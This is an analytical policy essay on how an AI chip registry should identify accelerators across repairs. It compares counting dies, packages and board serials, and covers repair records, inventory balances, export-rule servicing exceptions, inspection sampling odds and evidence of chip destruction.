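Proposals for tracking AI accelerators usually call for counting "chips" or "products" without specifying which part of the machine to count. That may not matter much for a one-time count, but a registry has to stay accurate after repairs that separate the parts. The most workable approach is to count packages, identify each one by a key or number held in its compute dies, and record its board and location separately.

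### What existing proposals count

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses "AI-specialized computational hardware" as its unit, shortened to "chips" or "compute." This broad term suits the report's argument that hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical, but a die, a module and a 72-GPU rack all fit it. The report also discusses security enclosures of different sizes. If an enclosure were the unit, inspectors would watch for anyone opening it, and every GPU replacement would trigger that check.

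Scher and Thiergart describe two ways of locating chips, and they imply different units. Inspectors visiting a data center would be "counting existing chips," which in practice means counting the modules or boards they can see. A remote location check would instead rely on a private key, held either in the AI chip or in "a secondary processor added alongside existing chips." If the added processor holds the key, a technician who moved that processor to another accelerator would move the identity too, unless a tamper-proof enclosure bound the processor to the original accelerator. Scher and Thiergart's executive summary doesn't mention repair.

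*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024) proposes that manufacturers register "high-end AI chips" and that owners report each transfer. Only two or three American vendors would have to register chips, since Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market. Each would presumably register the number it already ships with the product, which for Nvidia is the board's serial number.

Transfer reports would reveal some repairs by accident. In an ordinary RMA, the operator returns the failed GPU and the vendor sends a replacement, so the registry might receive two reports. If an operator's own workshop moved a package to another board, no one would file a report because nothing would change hands. Cheng worked on the proposal at the research group Convergence Analysis, whose summary of it doesn't mention repair.

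*ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes a nonprofit registry that would give every new chip "some kind of unique identifier." The registry's listed tasks cover creating, selling, renting and destroying chips, but not repairing them.

### The Chip Security Act counts products

The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to detect smuggled accelerators, could lead to an official registry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Representative Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defense bill would include the act.

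Negotiations were still under way on November 18, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The final wording may therefore differ from Huizenga's.

Huizenga's text applies to a "covered integrated circuit product," defined as "a certain integrated circuit, computer, or other product" in listed export-control categories. The Commerce Department may keep a record of these products, including "the location and current end-user of each such product." A GPU is an integrated circuit, and a rack of 72 GPUs is a computer. Commerce could therefore create one entry for the rack, 72 for its GPUs, or 73 for both, and still follow the text. If each rack had one entry, an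 operator could replace every GPU without changing the record.

Other versions are similarly broad. An earlier draft published by the House China Select Committee listed integrated circuits and computers in separate clauses. A related amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) uses the narrower-sounding "covered integrated circuit" but defines it to include a computer. This breadth makes sense in an export ban, because a smuggler shouldn't escape the rule by shipping a GPU inside a server, but in a registry the overlapping categories lead to double counting.

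Huizenga's text mentions repair in two provisions, neither of which determines whether a repaired accelerator is still the same product. Under the first, a US-headquartered company may attest that it has accounted for all its products only if it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal, and carries out or directly supervises the repairs. The second gives companies a reasonable time to repair a security mechanism before they must report that it has failed to confirm a product's location.

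The text also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the requirements to products inside the United States. A GPU sent from Malaysia to an American repair depot could therefore leave the system, then re-enter it as a new export.

The unit may depend on which security mechanism Commerce chooses. An on-site audit would probably list labels or boards. A company's attestation would rely on the company's own asset records, and a location check by network signal would identify whatever device held the key used to respond. Huizenga's text lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company, so one country's list might contain serial numbers and another's cryptographic keys, and nobody could reliably check the two lists for duplicates.

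Rehman, who mentions having no legal experience, argues that the record should be mandatory because it could later help verify a treaty. That is a good reason to keep one, but a list of racks would be of little use to treaty inspectors. The registry would also have to be cheap to run. The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version of the act to require $12 million in appropriated spending from 2026 to 2031, which wouldn't pay for officials to examine individual repairs.

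### Five possible rules

Each of these rules is a test for whether an accelerator found today is the one on the original list:

1. The die rule: it contains the same compute die.
2. The package rule: it is the same sealed package, on whatever board.
3. The serial rule: the module or superchip board beneath the package has the same serial number.
4. The slot rule: it occupies the same position in the same server.
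5. The record rule: an unbroken series of repair records connects it to the original entry.

The record rule needs one more provision, because after a repair the old entry could belong to either the machine with its new part or the part that was removed. Britain's current rule for cars favors the repaired machine. The table assumes the same for accelerators, so a replacement GPU takes over the old entry.

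| Case | Die rule | Package rule | Serial rule | Slot rule | Record rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard swap, old modules kept | Same | Same | Same | Same, even if GPUs trade places | Same, if recorded |
| Module swap | New | New | New | Same | Same, if recorded |
| Package moved to another board | Identity follows the silicon | Identity follows the package | Identity follows the receiving board | Identity follows the slot | Depends on which part the record favors |
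| Package with two compute dies | Two items | One item | One item, or one for two GPUs that share a number | One item | One item |
| Memory channels disabled | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same, if recorded |
| Dead die kept for scrap | Still listed, but hard to identify | Still listed | Still listed | Drops off the list | Listed only if the record covers removed parts |

The baseboard swap is the easiest case. All five rules keep the eight entries, as long as someone records the repair. Under the slot rule, though, if a technician puts two GPUs back in each other's positions, each takes over the other's identity and the list looks the same as before.

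In a module swap, the slot and record rules treat the new GPU as a continuation of the old one. A maintenance manager might want that, since the server still has eight GPUs and position 3 is working again. But an inspector would find every entry filled and no entry for the removed GPU. A registry using the record rule can open a second entry for the removed GPU, but it is then tracking objects as well as histories, and it needs one of the first three rules to recognize those objects.

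A package transplant can defeat the serial rule. Suppose a dishonest operator removes a working package from a declared module and solders it to a board that isn't on any list. The operator then buys a burned-out H100, solders its dead package to the declared board, and presents the result as a failed GPU. Under the serial rule, the declared accelerator is accounted for, because it appears to be in a storeroom. Under the die rule, it is missing, because its die is running on the unlisted board. If the inspector can't identify the die in the dead package, they should conclude that the declared die is unaccounted for, even if the label matches.

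Conversely, an operator could solder a smuggled package to a declared board whose own package had failed. Under the serial rule, the smuggled GPU would then have a legitimate entry.

All five rules correctly treat a GPU with disabled memory channels as the same GPU. None of them records the lost memory bandwidth, so the loss needs its own field.

The dead die raises the separate question of whether a GPU that can't compute should count at all. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rates, an operator with 100,000 GPUs would remove 400 to 800 a year. If it kept them all, it would have 2,000 to 4,000 in storage after five years. Under a treaty limit that counted every existing accelerator, these could use up to 4% of the operator's allowance, which would give it a reason to have them destroyed in front of an inspector. If dead GPUs didn't count, the operator would have a reason to declare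 working ones dead. A registry should therefore keep a failed GPU on the list until someone verifies its destruction or its return to the vendor.

Philosophers call the underlying disagreement the Ship of Theseus. In Plutarch's version, the Athenians replaced a ship's rotten planks one by one, and people argued over whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added someone who saved the old planks and built a second ship from them. Which ship counts as the original depends on why we are asking. A harbormaster collecting mooring fees cares about the ship at the dock, while someone looking for stolen timber would follow the planks. Limiting how many GPUs a site may run at once is like collecting mooring fees, and the slot rule handles it well enough. Detecting diversion is more like looking for the timber, so the registry has to follow whichever part would be valuable elsewhere.

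### The case for the compute die

An accelerator's identity should follow its compute die, which does the calculations that a treaty or an export rule is meant to control. The boards beneath it can't train a model on their own.

The die is also the hardest part to replace. Only a few factories can make silicon this advanced, while many electronics companies can assemble a circuit board. Someone with a spare GPU package can probably find or build a board for it, but a spare board isn't useful without a package.

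The identifiers in the die are also harder to alter than a label or a serial number stored on a board. Nobody repairs a die by replacing part of it, so the registry doesn't need to define how much of the original must remain, a question that complicates the rules for rebuilt aircraft and cars.

High-bandwidth memory is the only other serious candidate. It is also scarce, since three companies make nearly all of it, and having a lot of it helps distinguish an AI accelerator from an ordinary processor. But a B200 has eight memory stacks and two compute dies, so a list of stacks would be four times as long as a list of dies. Public documentation also doesn't show how an outsider would read an identifier from a stack.

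### What is wrong with the die rule

Unlike a gunsmith, who can read the number on a gun's frame, an inspector in a data center can't see a die. To learn anything about it, the inspector needs a working machine and help from the person under inspection.

Even with that help, the inspector may be unable to identify the die directly, because the ECID may be inaccessible and a dead or older GPU may be unable to sign with a device key. For some part of any large fleet, inspectors would have to infer the die from its board's serial number, which in practice means applying the serial rule.

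This is a strong objection to using the die as the only field in a registry, but a weaker one to using it as the definition of identity. A treaty can define an accelerator's identity by its silicon and still accept a serial number as evidence, as long as the registry marks that evidence as weaker. Tax law can similarly define income by what a person earned, even though the tax office often has to rely on receipts. If the treaty defined identity by the serial number, the operator with the burned-out H100 could argue that the declared accelerator was still in the storeroom.

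### Packages with more than one compute die

The other difficulty is that "the compute die" assumes there is only one, while a B200 has two and AMD's MI350X has several.

Counting dies would make a limit depend on how manufacturers divide up their silicon. A GPU built from several chiplets would use more of an operator's allowance than an equally powerful GPU built from one large die. If the limit counted packages instead, operators could fit more silicon under it as manufacturers put more in each package. A limit of 100,000 packages would allow 100,000 compute dies if every package were an H100 and 200,000 if every package were a B200.

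Packages are still the better unit for a registry. They match what operators buy and what software reports as a GPU, and ordinary repairs don't split them. Limits on computing power can use a separate capacity field, which they would need anyway because packages with the same number of dies can differ greatly in speed.

The activity logs have to use the same unit as the registry. In 30 days, a GB200 rack provides 51,840 GPU-hours if each package counts as one GPU, or 103,680 if each die does. If the registry listed dies but the logs recorded packages, an inspector using Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting would find half the rack's GPU-hours missing, even though the operator had hidden nothing.

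If the registry counts packages, the dies can still identify them. A match on any one die should be enough, since otherwise a B200 with one unreadable die would look like a new accelerator. If the two dies in a package are registered to different packages, the likely explanations are a misreading, a forgery or work at a packaging plant, and the inspector should find out which.

Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs suggests that device keys may already work at the package level. The registry should record the device key as the package's main identifier and add the ECIDs if Nvidia makes them readable.

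The registry should also treat an accelerator as beginning to exist when its finished package passes its final test. Factories discard dies that fail their tests, and an entry for each one would fill the registry with dies that were never used. Regulators could still check the registry against the factories' die counts, since every die made should be in a registered package, in the factory's stock or among its recorded rejects.

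### A layered entry

A registry can avoid relying on one number by giving each package an entry with four separate layers:

- Die: the device public key, any readable ECIDs and the number of compute dies.
- Module: the serial number of the board directly beneath the package.
- Baseboard: the serial number of the large board that the module plugs into.
- Place: the site, server and position.

For a GPU on a superchip board, the module layer holds that board's serial number and the entry number of the neighboring GPU, and the baseboard layer is empty. The GPU UUID and the PDI need their own fields until someone establishes whether they belong to the silicon or the board. Each entry also records the GPU's capacity, whether it works, and when and how each identifier was read.

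The die layer decides which accelerator it is, and the other layers help to explain what happened to it. Different repairs leave different patterns:

| Die | Module | Baseboard | Place | Likely event | Effect on the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | New | Same | Baseboard swap | Entry continues |
| New | New | Same | Same | Module swap | New entry; the old one stays open |
| Same | New | Any | Any | Package moved to another board | Entry continues with a new module number |
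| New | Same | Any | Any | Different package on a declared board, or a forged serial number | New entry; the old one stays open |
| Same | Same | Same | Same, but capacity is lower | Memory channel disabled | Entry continues with a lower capacity |
| No reading | Same label | None | Storeroom | Dead GPU, or a substitute with its label | Entry stays open, marked "die unverified" |

A plain list of serial numbers would miss the change in the fourth row because the board matches an existing entry, but the die layer shows that the silicon on it is different. The last row prevents anyone from closing an entry based on a label when that should require evidence from the die, but it doesn't solve the problem of the dead GPU.

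A layered entry also takes more work to forge. An operator who copies a sticker must also make the software report the same number, and even then can't produce the device key's signature. Harack and colleagues say more generally that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be combined to cover one another's weaknesses.

More fields bring more mistakes. A typing error in a baseboard number could look like an undeclared repair, and an inspector who sees thousands of such mismatches might start ignoring them. Giving the die layer priority helps, because a mismatch in another layer then needs an explanation but doesn't put the accelerator's identity in doubt. Older GPUs that can't sign would have to rely on the module layer, and the registry should show that their identities are less certain.

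Operators may object more to the place layer than to the others. A list of every GPU's server and position reveals how a data center is organized, and Harack and colleagues expect military and intelligence agencies to be among the users of AI hardware. The central registry could store only each GPU's site, leaving exact positions in the operator's records for inspectors to consult during a visit. It would then detect a GPU that appeared at two sites but miss a move to the next rack, which matters little to a treaty body.

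The same entries could serve several kinds of count. An export regulator could search for a device key that had appeared under a new owner. A treaty body could add up the capacity of all working packages, and a bank that had lent against a rack could look up the boards inside it.

If Congress passes Huizenga's wording, Commerce will have 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final, and must ask for public comment. The wording wouldn't prevent Commerce from defining each packaged accelerator as one product and treating the server around it as a location. But Commerce might have trouble filling in the module layer after a transplant, because the text doesn't name those who repair a product among the people it could require to supply information. It does name those who design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export one.

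## How should a repair be recorded and checked?

To tell an honest repair from a diversion, an inspector has to find out what happened to the part that was removed. A repair record should therefore link the identifiers removed to those installed, and stay open until someone other than the operator confirms receiving the old part or sees it destroyed. If 5% of GPUs change each year and the inventory is six months old, a random check of 300 GPUs at an honest site will find seven or eight changes on average, and an inspector with good repair records could explain nearly all of them.

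### What goes in the record

The technician should open the record while removing the part, because afterward the old and new parts may never be in the same building again. One repair can affect several GPUs, so each GPU needs its own line.

| Field | What to enter | What an inspector can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the old part failed and came out, and when the new one went in | Server logs and camera footage |
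| Place | Site, server or tray, and position | Position numbers from the server |
| Reason | Error code or symptom, and the part that seemed faulty | Error logs and the vendor's diagnosis |
| Part replaced | Module, baseboard, complex, superchip board or tray | The vendor's parts order |
| Old and new die identifiers | Device public key, plus any readable ECIDs | The old GPU's last signed report and a fresh one from the new GPU |
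| Old and new module identifiers | Board serial number, with a photograph of the label | The inventory and the vendor's shipping list |
| Old and new baseboard identifiers | Baseboard serial number | The management controller |
| Condition of each GPU removed | Working, faulty or unknown | The vendor's test results |
| Capacity | Computing power and memory before and after | The model's specifications |
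| Who did the work | Technician, employer and the person who approved the repair | The service ticket |
| Fate of each part removed | Returned, refurbished, scrapped or held, with the date and next holder | The next holder's own records |

The GPU UUID and PDI also need old and new values.

Operators might overlook the condition field because their own maintenance systems focus on the part that broke. But when a vendor replaces an eight-GPU complex because one GPU is faulty, the seven working GPUs are worth far more to a smuggler than the faulty one. A record that named only the faulty GPU would leave those seven unaccounted for.

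A dead GPU usually can't report its identifiers, so the technician has to copy them from the inventory. The record should mark them as copied, because a copied number isn't evidence that the GPU on the workbench is the one in the inventory. Identifiers that can't be read from the GPU should be recorded as "unreadable" and not left blank, since a blank might only mean that the technician forgot to check.

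Scrapping is the only one of the four possible fates that is final. A vendor can refurbish a returned GPU and sell it again, and an operator can repair one held in a storeroom. A registry could, for example, give operators 30 days to get the next holder's confirmation before it marks a record overdue.

Restarts, resets and memory-row substitutions don't need a repair record because they don't change any identifiers. A baseboard swap needs one, even if all eight GPUs stay, so that an inspector who sees a new baseboard number can look up the reason.

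### A balance that must close

Repair records explain individual changes. To check that nothing is missing from the records as a whole, an inspector can use the basic equation of stock accounting:

**Opening stock + arrivals − departures − destructions = closing stock**

Suppose a site starts with 100,000 GPUs. Over six months it receives 2,500 replacements, returns 2,300 failed GPUs to vendors and destroys 50. It should then have 100,150 GPUs, of which 100,000 are in servers and 150 are failed units in a storeroom. If the count left out the storeroom, the site would appear to have lost 150 GPUs.

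The balance also has to close for each identifier. Suppose the operator secretly sends 40 working GPUs elsewhere and fills their slots with 40 from the gray market. The site still has 100,150 GPUs, so the count closes. But when the inspector works out which identifiers should be there and compares them with those present, 40 are missing and 40 are unexpected.

An operator can still make both balances close by recording the 40 diverted GPUs as returned to the vendor and their substitutes as replacements. Only the vendor's books would reveal the fraud, because they have no matching arrivals or shipments. Vendors and repair depots therefore need to keep their own balances, and each departure from one holder should match an arrival at another.

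Some GPUs will always be in transit. If returns take two weeks, a site that sends back 2,300 in six months will have nearly 180 on the way at any moment. The registry should hold these in a separate transit account. Otherwise an inspector would have to treat them as missing, or the operator could explain any shortage by claiming that the missing GPUs were in transit.

### The US one-for-one rule

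US export law already has such a rule. eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a company export replacement parts without a new license if each one replaces a part in lawfully exported equipment. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the supplier or to a foreign firm the supplier controls.

Other RPL conditions also suit accelerators. The replacement must not improve the equipment's basic performance, so an exporter couldn't use RPL to turn an H100 server into an H200 server. A smuggled rack doesn't qualify, because it wasn't lawfully exported. Companies can't use RPL to stockpile spares abroad, but they can replace spares allowed by the original authorization as technicians use them. An operator that replaces one or two GPUs a day would therefore need the original authorization to cover a reasonable number of spares.

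How RPL treats the larger assemblies in AI servers is less clear. Its main provision covers subassemblies, and eCFR gives the example of a circuit board with mounted components. A GPU module or superchip board seems to fit. But the definition excludes "major subsystems" composed of several subassemblies, which might describe eight modules on a baseboard. An exporter might then have to rely on a separate provision for replacing defective equipment, which doesn't cover equipment worn out by normal use.

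RPL's availability for AI chips also needs checking. As of July 9, 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* listed RPL among the few exceptions available for advanced AI chips and computers going to certain restricted destinations, including China, or to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. In June, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reported that exporters selling to such companies still needed a license unless one of the listed exceptions applied.

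The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, amended the part of the regulations that contains RPL. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this removed "a number of license exceptions." RPL is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal alone doesn't suggest that RPL will disappear. But the July list predates the amendment, so an exporter should check the current text before relying on it.

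RPL may matter to more repairs because the Bureau of Industry and Security now also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers them meets reporting requirements. For other operators in those countries, a replacement GPU could need a license or an exception.

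RPL's main weakness as a model for a treaty is its record-keeping. eCFR sets special record-keeping requirements for replacement parts for military items and certain security scanners, but not for AI chips. Exporters of those items must record what they repaired, the type of repair, its location, the recipients, the quantity, the destination country and a certification that the old part was destroyed or returned. They don't have to record serial numbers, although the same regulation requires them when a company temporarily imports certain firearms for servicing. RPL also doesn't specify how to destroy a part or what counts as proof of destruction.

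### Certificates that list changed parts

A computer maker can already sign a list of a machine's parts and let others add signed updates. The *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, defines both documents. The manufacturer issues a platform certificate, which describes the machine as it left the factory and can include its components' serial numbers. A company that later changes the machine can issue a delta certificate, which lists only the parts added, modified or removed. Each delta certificate refers to the certificate before it, so a verifier can trace the changes back to the factory.

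For example, a server maker could issue a certificate listing eight GPU modules. After a technician replaced the third, a delta certificate would list one module removed and one added. It would keep the server's original serial number, as the standard requires, and omit the other seven modules.

Replacing the system board can break the chain of certificates, because platform certificates depend on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that is usually on that board. The Trusted Computing Group doesn't allow a delta certificate for a change of TPM, and lists such a change as a reason to revoke the original certificate. The server would then need a new platform certificate, and the registry would need a repair record linking the new certificate to the old chain. An inspector who checked only the certificates would mistake the server for a new machine, even though its GPUs were unaffected.

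In January 2026, the Trusted Computing Group published version 2.1 of the standard, which also lets the issuer record how it collected the information about each component. This could help an inspector distinguish a number read through software from one typed in by hand. However, the group lets any entity issue a platform certificate and leaves the verifier to decide which issuers to trust. A delta certificate signed by the operator is still the operator's own statement, though the signature makes it harder to disown later.

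The 2020 version has no field for why a repair was made or where the removed part went. A delta certificate could therefore supply the "old and new identifiers" in a repair record, but it could not show what happened to the old GPU.

Intel's system for some multiprocessor servers has a similar gap, since removing a processor requires no registration. The system applies to SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive computations, in which the processors in one server share a set of secret keys. When a technician installs a new processor, Intel checks it against a database of processors it has certified, then issues a certificate admitting it to that server. The existing processors share their keys with it only after this check.

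Intel's system shows that a manufacturer can check each new part online, though the server must first start with SGX disabled and then restart with the new certificate. A similar system for GPUs would give a registry reliable evidence that a part had been added. But an owner can also reset an SGX server so that the same processors receive a new shared identity, which helps with recycling machines but makes them harder to track. A GPU registry should therefore keep each package's own key and treat any shared identity as temporary.

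### A fingerprint of the factory's records

A registry also needs a list of which chips exist. TSMC's die records could provide this if the company protected them with the public fingerprint, or cryptographic commitment, that nacicankaya proposes.

The method uses a Merkle tree. TSMC would hash each die's identifier, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single value, the root, remained. It would publish only the root, and a new root whenever it added a batch. Changing any identifier in the record would change the root. To show an inspector that a particular die was in a list of a million, TSMC would need to disclose only that die's identifier and about 20 hashes.

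nacicankaya is concerned about insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people suspected of stealing TSMC's process secrets, and somebody with similar access might alter production records to hide diverted chips. A commitment published before a dispute is more convincing than one published after it, when a government could claim that TSMC had already changed the record under pressure.

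The commitment would not reveal entries that were false from the start or show where a chip went after leaving the factory. It also helps only if inspectors can read a die's identifier, which may not be possible on an AI accelerator. For repairs, inspectors would mainly use it to check that an unfamiliar GPU came from TSMC's recorded production and not from an undeclared batch.

Operators could use the same method for their repair records. If an operator had to publish a new root every day, it couldn't pass off a record added after the inspector's choice as an old one. Without this requirement, an operator who learned which 300 GPUs an inspector had chosen could write repair records for the missing ones overnight. The details would stay private until an inspector asked for them, which would ease what Harack and colleagues call the "transparency-security tradeoff," the fear that the openness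 needed for verification makes a state less secure. An operator could still plan ahead and file a false record on the day of the diversion.

### How many changes should an inspector expect?

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and replaces 5% of them a year, a rate assumed for illustration. If its list of which GPU is at each position is six months old, 2,500 entries, or 2.5%, are out of date. An inspector who checks 300 random entries against the installed GPUs should find an average of 300 × 2.5% = 7.5 mismatches caused by ordinary replacements. The chance of finding none is about one in 2,000.

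If repair records explain 98% of the changes, 50 stale entries remain unexplained, and the average number in a sample of 300 falls to 0.15. About one honest inspection in seven would still find at least one unexplained mismatch, so a single mismatch should prompt questions rather than an accusation. Two or more would occur by chance in about 1% of honest inspections.

The assumed 5% is six to twelve times the rates of 0.4% to 0.8% calculated for the Delta supercomputer. At those rates, the same inspection would find 0.6 to 1.2 mismatches on average before anyone consulted the repair records. IBM's figure of 2% to 5% a month is much higher, but it includes hardware other than GPUs. The 5% is therefore a cautious planning figure for modules that technicians replace one at a time.

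Boards with several GPUs increase the number of changes. The next table assumes that 5% of GPUs fail each year and that every failure requires replacing the whole unit.

| Unit replaced | GPUs changed per failure | Stale entries after six months | Mismatches in a sample of 300 | Unexplained mismatches if records cover 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 1 | 2.5% | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Superchip board | 2 | 5% | 15 | 0.3 |
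| Compute tray | 4 | 10% | 30 | 0.6 |

The figures for boards and trays are slightly too high because two failures sometimes occur in the same unit. They also leave out failures of the processors on these boards, which would add more changes. If whole trays are replaced, about 7,500 healthy GPUs would leave the site in six months along with 2,500 faulty ones.

The number of repair records doesn't grow in the same way, since one record can cover all four GPUs in a tray. But losing that record leaves all four unexplained, so mismatches will tend to come in groups. An inspector who finds a mismatch should read the neighboring GPUs before deciding how serious it is.

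If the operator of the single-module site diverted 1,000 GPUs, or 1% of the total, and replaced them with others, the average sample would contain three more mismatches. Without repair records, the inspector would expect 10.5 mismatches instead of 7.5, a difference that could easily be chance. With good records, the inspector would expect about 3.15 instead of 0.15, and would have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted GPU.

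This works only if the operator hasn't filed false repair records for the diverted GPUs. Adding 250 false records to 2,500 genuine ones raises the apparent replacement rate from 5% to 5.5%, which nobody would notice. A sample of 300 GPUs has only about a 53% chance of including any of the 250 diverted ones, and even then the inspector would find a plausible repair record.

The inspector should therefore also sample the repair records. About one in eleven of the 2,750 is false, so a random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one false record. The inspector then asks the vendor, not the operator, whether the old GPU in each sampled record arrived. This takes far less work than reading hundreds more GPUs, but it works only if the vendors keep accurate records and aren't part of the scheme.

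### One refurbished module, two sites

A GPU put back into service after a return is a good test of a registry, because a legitimate GPU can look like a duplicate. Suppose an H100 at site A has device key K and board serial number 1001.

In March, the GPU stops responding. A technician replaces it and opens a repair record, copying key K from the inventory and serial number 1001 from the label. The vendor confirms the delivery two weeks later, and the registry moves K's entry from site A to the vendor's repair depot.

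In May, the depot finds that the package is good but the board's power circuits have failed. It moves the package to a spare board, serial number 2002, and reports the change. K's entry now has a new module number, and the depot scraps board 1001. In July, the vendor ships the repaired GPU to site B as a replacement. When site B's server starts, the GPU signs a fresh report with key K, and the registry moves the entry to site B.

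The registry contains one entry for the package throughout. A list of serial numbers would instead show 1001 at the depot indefinitely and 2002 as a newly made GPU. It would overstate the world's supply by one H100 for every such repair, and a smuggler could use the surplus entries as cover.

If the depot forgets to report the new board, site B's reading still shows what happened, because key K is already in the registry. The software would flag the key as being in two places, and the vendor could correct the entry. The conflict would be more serious if site A had recorded the GPU as "held in storeroom" when it started up at site B. Site A may have forgotten to record the return, or it may have sold a working GPU and kept a dead one under its label. The inspector should ask site A to produce the module and ask site B who supplied theirs.

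Neither operator could find this problem alone, because each site's list looks plausible. The check requires a registry that covers both sites and the depot, but neither operator needs to learn about the other.

| Problem | How the registry finds it | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The same device key has two current locations | Late paperwork or a shared attestation key entered by mistake | Ask both GPUs to sign fresh messages at the same time |
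| Orphaned entry | An open entry has no current reading and no confirmed holder | A lost return receipt | Trace the last shipment with the carrier and vendor |
| Orphaned GPU | A GPU signs with a key that has no entry | A new replacement that nobody registered | Compare the key with the manufacturer's sales records |
| Unreadable entry | The GPU can't sign, and the evidence is only a label or an old record | A dead or older GPU | Try the management controller or test port, then treat the die as unverified |

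Registry software can search for all four problems every night, but the thresholds matter. If it flagged each returned GPU as an orphan on the day it left, the site in the earlier example would have nearly 180 GPUs in transit on its orphan list, and the few suspicious ones would be hard to spot.

### What should prove that a GPU was scrapped?

A recycler's receipt shows that somebody delivered material to the recycler, but not that the material included the GPU in the inventory or that the recycler didn't resell it. To close the GPU's inventory entry, an inspector needs evidence that identifies the package and shows that its compute dies can never run again.

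The first part is straightforward if the GPU still works. With the server disconnected from outside networks, the inspector has the GPU sign a fresh attestation report, then keeps the GPU in sight until it is destroyed. This would suit an operator retiring old GPUs to make room under a treaty limit.

The destruction has to reach the silicon, because a repair shop could still move the package to another board if the operator only cut up the original board or drilled through the label. The operator should remove the heat sink, photograph the package markings and crush or shred the package until every compute die is in fragments. A camera can record the process, but the inspector should control the camera or be in the room. If the fragments are sealed in a numbered bag, a laboratory can later confirm that they came from the right kind of chip.

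If a GPU is dead, the inspector can compare its label and package markings with earlier records, and should ask for its last signed report and the error logs from the failure. These checks would not detect a relabeled substitute with matching markings, so the registry should record the destruction but keep the entry marked "die unverified."

An inspector could deter that substitution by sending a few dead packages, chosen at random, to a laboratory that can open them and read the fuses. Suppose an operator presents 200 dead packages for scrapping and 40 are substitutes. A random sample of 20 would include at least one substitute about 99% of the time. However, the laboratory could identify a substitute only if the registry had the original ECIDs, either from a baseline reading or from the manufacturer's records. Without them, the laboratory could confirm that a package contained H100 silicon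 but not which H100 it was.
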